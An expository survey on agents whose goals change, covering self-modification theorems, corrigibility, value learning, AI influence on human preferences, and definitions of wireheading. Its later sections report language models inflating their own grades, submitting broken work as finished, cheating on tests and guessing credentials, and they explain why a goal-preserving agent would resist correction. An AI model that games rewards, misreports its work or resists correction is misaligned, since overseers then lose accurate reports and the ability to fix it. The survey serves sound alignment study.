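A commenter suggested a fourth agent, which judges the future by its present utility function but foresees that its later self will choose by a different one. The theatre lover would look for ways to get her future golfing self into a theatre, or would avoid golf courses. Heinisch at first thought the proposal was equivalent to Agent 2. The commenter explained that "Agent 4" would refuse the Simpleton Gambit, because it cares whether its current function is satisfied in the future and gets nothing from satisfying the Simpleton's. It is effectively a set of agents, one for each utility function, playing a game against one another. Heinisch corrected the indices in the formula and said the agent was no longer really AIXI. She said she didn't know what to do with it, but she liked it.

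A small game from the same thread illustrates the difference. An agent chooses between A and B twice. Its original utility function assigns 10 to the sequence AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. Between the two moves, a program predictably swaps the values of AA and AB in the agent's memory.

An agent that ignores the swap plays A first, expecting to play A again. By the second move, its function gives AB a higher value than AA, so it plays B and finishes with −1 by the original function. An agent that foresees the swap works backwards. If it opens with A, its later self will play B, for −1. If it opens with B, its later self will compare BA at 0 with BB at 1 and play B again. So it opens with B and gets 1.

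| Agent | Moves | Worth by the original function | Worth by the swapped function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, which ignores the swap | A, B | −1 | 10 |
| Agent 3, which judges by its final function | A, B | −1 | 10 |
| Agent 4, which foresees the swap | B, B | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 4, if it can block the program | A, A | 10 | −1 |

Agent 1 makes by mistake the same moves that Agent 3 makes on purpose. Heinisch thought Agent 1 would make this mistake because AIXI does not model itself as part of its environment.

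The commenters assumed the swap would happen. If Agent 4 could block the program, it would keep the original 10. It would sacrifice up to nine units for the chance to do so, whether the program was a virus or a repair by its own programmers.

### What Everitt and colleagues proved

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved general results about agents that can rewrite themselves. In their model of goal change, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its next utility function. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ < 1. They compare three agents that closely resemble three in Heinisch's post and its comments.

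| Agent | Function that judges the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Attitude to changing its function | Nearest in Heinisch's thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will hold by then | Present or future, with the same result | Seeks it | Agent 2 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | Agent 1 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one its later self will have | Avoids it | Agent 4 |

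The running example in "A Definition of Wireheading" is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command instead of a move, and this command sets its utility function to always return 1.

By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent can do no better than submit this kind of command at every step. It then expects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. With γ = 0.9 that is 10, while honest play worth 0.5 a step would total 5. The agent may then care only about surviving to keep receiving this utility, or it may not care whether it is switched off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which to expect.

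Agent 2 differs from the hedonistic agent only in scoring the present step by its present function. This lets it count a change of function as a loss and sometimes refuse the Gambit. The hedonistic agent applies the new function to the present step as well, so it never counts the change as a loss.

According to Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in how they modify it, because it assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid damaging itself.

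Theorem 16 is the positive result that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a successor that would act suboptimally by that function after some observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability and foresees what the successor would do. Adopting the successor is therefore strictly worse by the original function than staying the same, so an optimal agent would not have done it. The same argument applies to each later step. In the chess example, if the altered agent would earn only 0.1 a step, the realistic agent values the command at no more than 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, even if submitting it loses no utility now, and prefers the 5 it gets from honest play.

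Theorem 16 shows that the agent in the model makes only harmless modifications to its utility function, even though it can make any modification at any time and knows what each would do. For changes to the utility function, this disproves a claim by one reader of Heinisch's companion post, who insisted that adjusting the equations was pointless because every such machine will wirehead once it is able to and understands how. Hibbard had earlier proved a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true even of agents that don't know what their modifications would do.

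The theorem does not rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report wins, which is what Everitt and colleagues call wireheading. It also covers only the course of events that the agent's choices bring about, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for situations the agent should never reach.

The rule also makes a realistic agent resist if its designers specified the original function wrongly and want to change it. Such an agent lacks what researchers call corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. It does accept modifications that leave its behaviour essentially unchanged, such as a rewrite that speeds up its calculations. Otherwise, the rule blocks wireheading without distinguishing it from improvement.

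### Learning values without rigging the lesson

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, looked for an agent that could acquire new values without manipulating the process. An agent that learns by asking people could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask leading questions. Armstrong illustrated the danger with an example based on a joke by the comedian Eddie Izzard. In the example, an agent considers it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that causing deaths is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

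If the agent judges everything by its present, evenly divided values, it will prefer not to ask. Without asking, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, half the time the answer will be "cake" and it will bake one, worth 0.5, and half the time the answer will be "death" and it will cause three, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. The rule that protected the realistic agent from wireheading therefore prevents this agent from learning.

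Armstrong's remedy is to score each outcome by the values that are correct in that outcome. The utility of a world w becomes

U(w) = Σᵤ P(u is correct | w) · u(w).

If the answer is "cake", one cake is now worth 1, and if the answer is "death", three deaths are worth 3. Asking is therefore worth 2 on average, more than the 1.5 for not asking. The conflict with Theorem 16 also disappears, because U never changes. The agent's goal was always to do whatever is right, and it has only learned what that is. The caloric case looks similar if the AI's real goal was always whatever its makers were trying to describe.

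A cleverer agent can still cheat if it works out in advance that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying officially undecided leads to three deaths, each counted at half value, worth 1.5 in total. So the agent avoids asking. Armstrong therefore adds a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics": whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give any set of values later must equal the probability it gives them now. An agent that already knows the answer must therefore already hold the values that go with it.

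This condition still leaves a loophole. If the agent knows that one option is three times easier than the other, but not which, its expected utility is 1.5. If it then expects to hear that the harder option is the moral one, its expected utility falls to 1, so it will avoid hearing this, even though cake and death each remain at 50%. Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the condition to hold given any fact. This comes close to the missing test, because it forbids pressing a button that makes every future seem perfect but allows listening to an honest answer that could go either way. But he wasn't sure how to build such an agent, and suspected that the full condition might be too strict to be useful.

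His second proposal is easier to write down. When the agent's function changes from u to v, it receives compensation for the difference:

new utility = v − E(v, if the change happens) + E(u, if it does not).

If the agent expects 10 from keeping u and 4 from switching to v, it receives v − 4 + 10 if it switches, which it also expects to be 10. It therefore gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. In the two-step game, however, this agent would play A and then B, like Agent 1, because it does not take into account what its later self will do. It will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

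The indifference applies only to changes that the agent's program prescribes, because Armstrong wanted the agent to keep resisting illegitimate ones. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which changes are legitimate, and devas's difficulty with the exceptions applies here too.

### Preferences that an AI can influence

The goals that change can also be those of the people an AI serves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an AI that can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates each showing at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the AI adds up the ratings he gives at the time, the total is zero after two showings and +100 after three, so it converts him.

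This AI treats Bob as Agent 2 treats itself. An AI that judges by his final opinion, as Agent 3 would, converts him even if it has time for only one showing. An AI that judges by his initial opinion leaves him alone, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and pulls him back if he recovers. It can also make people miserable. For example, if Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, the AI pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he would hate it.

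Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either encourages bad influence or is so cautious that the AI often can't do anything. Their own objective, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It permits a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Applied to an agent's own goals, ParetoUD would reject both the Simpleton Gambit and the programmers' correction, because each scores lower than doing nothing under the old utility function.

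They also found that a different story about the same numbers could make the influence seem desirable, for example if Bob is a patient who hates his physiotherapy at first and is later glad of it. They conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine what the AI should do. If so, none of Heinisch's agents could provide a general test of legitimate change, since the agents differ only in which function they use and what they predict.

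Nora Ammann looks instead at how a change comes about. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, her series of LessWrong posts, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor prevent legitimate ones. In one of her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, and he comes to love it after weeks of attentive listening. Elsa comes to love it after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil the taste. Unlike Elsa, Daniel directed the process and could have stopped at any point. Finley, who acquires the taste through a recommendation algorithm, falls somewhere in between.

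The Simpleton Gambit is illegitimate by this standard, whichever utility function is used to judge it, because a Simpleton can never change course again. The standard is less useful for judging a programmer's correction, because the AI doesn't direct that change at all. One reader also objected that some good changes are dangerous to stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes a working version of the distinction in its instructions for classifying conversations. Under these instructions, helping a user articulate values they already held does not count as distortion, nor does correcting a factual mistake on which a moral view depended. Whoever applies the instructions must also look for "critical distance" and "genuine learning", which leaves much to their judgement.

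*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment that used chatbots to make some people's moral judgements stricter and others' more lenient, with a control group for comparison. At three points in time, participants rated how immoral various acts were. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, and the change persisted. A good teacher might produce the same result, so this alone doesn't make the change a distortion. Whether it is one depends on whether the chatbot gave people reasons they could examine or merely wore them down.

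In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want AI designers to govern how people's preferences develop, not only satisfy the preferences people have now. Their criteria include that changes be well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Endorsement has the old problem of timing, because Bob endorses his conversion once it is complete. Asking him beforehand is better but not foolproof because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, questions help form the preferences they are supposed to measure. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. An AI that asks Bob for permission could therefore get the answer it wants by choosing its words, just as Armstrong's agent could with its programmers.

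## Later definitions and tests on trained models

Researchers soon used "wireheading" for nearly opposite things. In the thread under Heinisch's post, Tim Tyler had wanted to reserve the word for the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent accepts a change to itself, and to find another name for tricks played on the senses. Hibbard thought the delusion box, which is such a trick, was the natural extension of the term to machines. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, also use the word for an agent that subverts its evidence or its reward. They left self-modifying agents to the companion paper that compares hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. Everitt and Hutter's usage therefore excludes an AI that resets its own utility function, which Tyler would consider a prime example of wireheading.

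Their narrower sense made a mathematical rule possible. In their running example, a chess agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and a clever enough agent alters its sensors so that they always report 1. Everitt and Hutter want the agent to treat reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. For each state s of the world it makes two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensors will report the reward r, and C(r | s) is the probability that r is what the state is really worth. The agent may take an action only if

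B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might bring about. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has no idea which positions count as wins. Then C(1 | s) is one third. If the agent has doctored its sensors, B(1 | s) is 1, so the rule forbids the doctoring.

For a single choice, they prove that an agent under this rule values an action a at

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

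summed over states s and candidate utility functions u. The reported reward has dropped out, so faking it gains nothing. The agent can still learn from rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you that there is milk, but seeing milk should. Doctoring the sensors is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

Applying Heinisch's definition requires knowing the true utility, whereas this rule needs only the agent's uncertainty about it. The designers also don't have to list the forbidden actions, but they do have to supply a C that agrees with B whenever the sensors work. Everitt and Hutter left open how to do that robustly.

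### The weather AI

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, who devised the cake-or-death example, tried to define wireheading. He discusses a post without naming its author, but its definition, in terms of true and substitute utility, is plainly Heinisch's. Armstrong calls this definition "too general" because it covers nearly every case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. He does accept that all wireheading is a case of Goodhart's law.

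Armstrong's own definition is that an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards an implicit goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that was meant to measure the goal and fails to do so afterwards. The channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures. His example is an AI rewarded for raising air pressure. The table applies both definitions to it, taking the makers' wish for better weather as the true utility. The last row is an addition to Armstrong's cases.

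| What the weather AI does | Heinisch | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Threatens the people who decide its reward | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Builds a small dome over each barometer and pumps in air | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Wireheading | Not wireheading |
| Builds one dome around the planet and pumps in air | Not wireheading, if people get the weather they wanted | Not wireheading |
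| Finds that the barometers are stuck on "high" and stops work | Wireheading | Not wireheading |

The carbon dioxide does raise the pressure, but it also makes the air dangerous to breathe, so the AI is exploiting a gap between "higher pressure" and what its makers wanted. Armstrong excludes the case because the AI has changed the whole atmosphere, which is as large as the thing it was supposed to improve. He adds in a footnote that Heinisch's definition would cover the case if the AI's model left out what the air is made of. The definition would cover it even if the model were perfect, since the error can lie in the function alone.

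The domes are harder to classify under Armstrong's definition. If they grow until they merge, clear wireheading turns gradually into clear non-wireheading, so there must be ambiguous cases in between. Heinisch's definition handles this better in that it measures the gradual change. If the domes cover a fraction f of the atmosphere and every barometer reads the maximum, true utility is roughly f and substitute utility is 1, so the gap is roughly 1 − f and shrinks steadily to zero as the domes grow. But she sets no minimum gap, so a dome over 99% of the planet would still count as wireheading. One reader doubted that the middle cases would arise often, because no reasonably simple utility function would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes.

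Armstrong's definition better separates cheating on a measurement from ordinary narrow-mindedness. A school that teaches to the test is optimising a proxy, but its pupils still learn skills and facts, so he doesn't call it wireheading. Under Heinisch's definition, it is wireheading if the school's true goal is education. Armstrong also thinks the word probably doesn't fit a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling forever to hit the same targets, because it was meant to go round and hit targets, and its world contained little else. He thinks the same trick in a rich city-building game would look more like wireheading, so the classification depends heavily on judgement about what is narrow.

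Armstrong's definition misses an AI that exploits a fault it didn't cause, as the last row of the table shows. Such an AI has manipulated nothing, even if it exploits the fault deliberately. Heinisch's distinction between exploiting a gap and creating one covers this case.

Both definitions depend on somebody's goal, but Stuart Armstrong (2019) is more explicit about whose. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, he argues that an AI that tricks a human tester into pressing its reward button is wireheading if its makers wanted an honest verdict. If the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the makers want out of the building, the same behavior counts as efficient rather than as wireheading. A commenter added that heroin addicts may feel that they are getting what they want. Armstrong mostly agreed, but said that as a news addict he had done things he didn't want to do before,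 during or after doing them.

A newsletter writer who summarised Armstrong's definition thought the category was too fuzzy to help anyone find a solution. The writer would have been surprised if a remedy fixed all wireheading but not other "specification gaming", in which an AI satisfies its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Another reader asked why wireheading should be separated from other failures when the remedy was always a reward that matched the real goal. The answer was that different failures might need different remedies, which seems right for at least some cases. For example, locking the file that holds a robot's counting rule stops the robot from rewriting the rule but doesn't correct a rule that counts the wrong thing, and correcting the rule doesn't stop the robot from replacing it.

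### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Tom Everitt commented under Armstrong's post that he had stopped using the word "wireheading". He used "reward hacking" for any case in which the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance. He divided it into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering, in which it modifies that process. He thought Armstrong had defined tampering with the measurement of a goal.

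"Reward hacking" has since become a common official term. NIST, the American standards agency, uses it for models converging in training on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. "Tampering" has remained a more technical term. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and look for designs that remove the incentive for each.

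*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a later post, has a list of four. The examples here use the cleaning robot.

| Term in the post | What the agent does | How a cleaning robot might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming, or reward hacking | Arranges the world to score highly in an unintended way | Sweeps the dirt under the rugs |
| Reward function input tampering | Gives the reward function false inputs | Covers its camera with a picture of a clean room |
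| Reward function tampering | Changes the reward function | Rewrites the counting rule to return ten |
| Wireheading | Alters the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm | Sets the stored reward to its maximum |

Here "wireheading" again has a narrow meaning, close to a literal wire in the brain. This meaning excludes both of Heinisch's points of attack. Altering the stored utility function resembles reward function tampering, and altering the stored history is closest to input tampering, because the function takes the history as input.

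*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists an agent's beliefs among the things the agent can corrupt, and these match the history more closely. A cleaning robot that loses reward when it sees dirt has a reason to close its eyes. Hibbard's remedy removes that reason by scoring the robot on its model of the room. But the robot then has a reason to edit the memory that holds its belief, or the routine that updates it.

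Majha and colleagues also simulated four of the simpler attacks. Planning programs moved around grids of 7 to 20 squares a side, looking for a square that gave reward. Depending on the attack, a special tile replaced the reward signal, the reward function, the observations or the routine that produced them. In the reward-signal version, the tile set the reward to about 10¹⁶ at every step. Programs with short planning horizons sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that looked far enough ahead used it consistently. This confirms the theory for programs built to maximise a number, but is less informative about models that learn their behaviour in training.

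A reader of *Clarifying wireheading terminology* suggested that having the AI judge its plans by its present values, applied to a model of the world, would deal with everything in the list except specification gaming. Another reader replied that this depends on the values, since an AI whose values came from a language model trained on human writing might rate very highly a plan to type a command that brings on an amazingly good feeling.

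### Language models that grade themselves or cheat on tests

Africa and Ting (2025) tested the incentive in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In one condition, an outside score set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

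The experiment's theory uses the delusion box calculation, but with no uncertainty about whether the box exists. If the model can always give itself a reward of 1 and honest work earns at most 0.2 on average, each honest step earns at least 0.8 less on average than self-reward, however much future rewards are discounted.

Llama behaved as predicted on the summaries. When the grade it gave itself set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under outside scoring, both were about 0.20. The average grade on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when it set the reward, and by about 0.55 when it didn't. The 0.55 is partly due to how accuracy was measured, as word overlap with a reference summary, because even a good summary seldom scores near 1. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence, because only the link to reward had changed.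 Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task well, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

The models gave false grades to the rule that turned grades into rewards, but never rewrote the rule itself. This makes their behavior input tampering, although one could also call it gaming a rule that anybody could satisfy by writing "1". It is clearly wireheading under Armstrong's definition, since a grade is a narrow channel meant to measure a summary. It is also wireheading under Heinisch's definition if the true utility is what the experimenters wanted. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a kind of reward hacking that needs its own remedy, which is to keep the model away from its reward signal. They warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades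 to influence whether people deploy them.

To get a clear case of a model altering its reward process, researchers have had to give the model access to that process. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a testbed that lets a model in training write to its own evaluator, so that it can corrupt the evaluator and score highly whether or not its solutions are correct. Both definitions cover such corruption if the makers' purpose is again taken as the goal. The set-up is deliberately artificial, because a developer can usually withhold write permission.

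Models can cheat on flawed or missing tests without such permission. *why do models task game*, an August 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a task in which models had to make a chart appear in under 150 milliseconds without spoiling how it looked. Most models managed this about one time in three. The instructions said that the automatic check on speed and appearance was temporarily off, and that a model that failed should undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. In one attempt, DeepSeek v4 Pro had a version that took 224 milliseconds and looked right, and another that took 143 but was only a 7.7% match for the original output. It noted in its written reasoning that the automatic check would not catch the difference, and submitted the faster version as finished. Such conduct was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 attempts.

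DeepSeek altered neither the check nor its inputs, so in Everitt's terms this is gaming. It is wireheading under Heinisch's definition if the user's wishes are the true utility. It probably isn't under Armstrong's, because the chart did become faster, just as pupils drilled for a test do learn something. But one could argue that the "ready" label is a narrow channel and that the model put a false entry in it.

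How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all now older models. Most of the categories it lists involve flawed tests, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 also tried to change the constraints of a task, which is closer to tampering. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that on 20 hard coding tasks, nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

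Rates are higher on impossible problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of any earlier Anthropic model. Some of the difference between the two rates may come from cases in which the model assumed the user wanted it to pass the tests. That doesn't explain the 20.0% of problems on which it cheated despite being told not to.

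Cheating can also begin with a mistake by the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that some training exercises in computer use accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. The model then began guessing them in other exercises too. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs, and reports that Mythos 5.1 cheats successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. Heinisch's definition covers guessing credentials by the makers' standard, because it is an unintended action that a badly designed exercise rewarded. Armstrong's definition does not cover it, because the guessing leaves the reward process and its inputs unchanged.

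Some real cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on coding agents, distinguishes altering the tests from tailoring a program to the tests the agent can see. In one of its examples, an agent acknowledged a rule against modifying the tests but then added a file to the test folder. This changed part of the process that judges the work, but the agent may have done it only to reproduce the bug, not to cheat.

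### True utility without a utility function

In all these verdicts under Heinisch's definition, the true utility was that of the people who built or used the model. The definition is much harder to apply using the model's own utility. Her readers had already raised the case of a brain-like AI with no written goal, and a language model is a real example. Its developers write reward functions, but the training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the numbers inside the model that determine its output. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* cautions that the reward function need not be the trained system's goal. Once people are using the model, there is usually no reward for it to seize.

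A reader of *Defining AI wireheading* gave an example of how much an AI's goal could differ from the one its makers intended. More air blocks more cosmic radiation, so an AI trained to raise air pressure might instead acquire the goal of shielding the Earth. It would do well throughout training, then enclose the planet in iron, which would fully serve its own goal but be far from what its makers wanted. Under Armstrong's definition this is clearly not wireheading, because the AI has not tampered with the barometers that measure air pressure.

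The self-grading Llama is even harder to classify. A reward of 0.95 was a success if the model's true utility was the training reward, but close to total failure if that utility was the experimenters' wish for good summaries. The true utility could also have been a goal of the model's own, but nobody has shown that it had one. It is also unclear whether anything inside the Llama works as a substitute utility function computed from a model of the world. Training could have made high grades more likely without creating either a goal or such a function.

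Experiments can narrow the possibilities. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended on what the model believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A crude habit wouldn't respond to those beliefs. A simple wish to follow instructions doesn't explain everything either, because some models ignored orders to undo their work or kept improving it after being told that no more was needed. But these results don't identify a goal, and reading the model's reasoning often doesn't help. A model about to misreport its work may write only that it will now summarise what it has done.

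The same study found behaviour close to Heinisch's idea of a score computed on a flattering picture of the world. DeepSeek sometimes made rough calculations biased towards concluding that it might have succeeded, and regularly found excuses for believing them, much like the man who persuades himself that his failed project went well. Honest estimates should be too pessimistic about as often as they are too optimistic, so a consistent bias towards success is some evidence that the model is exploiting the error. This evidence is not conclusive, because training that rewards finished work could produce the same bias in a model with no goal of its own for the estimates to undermine.
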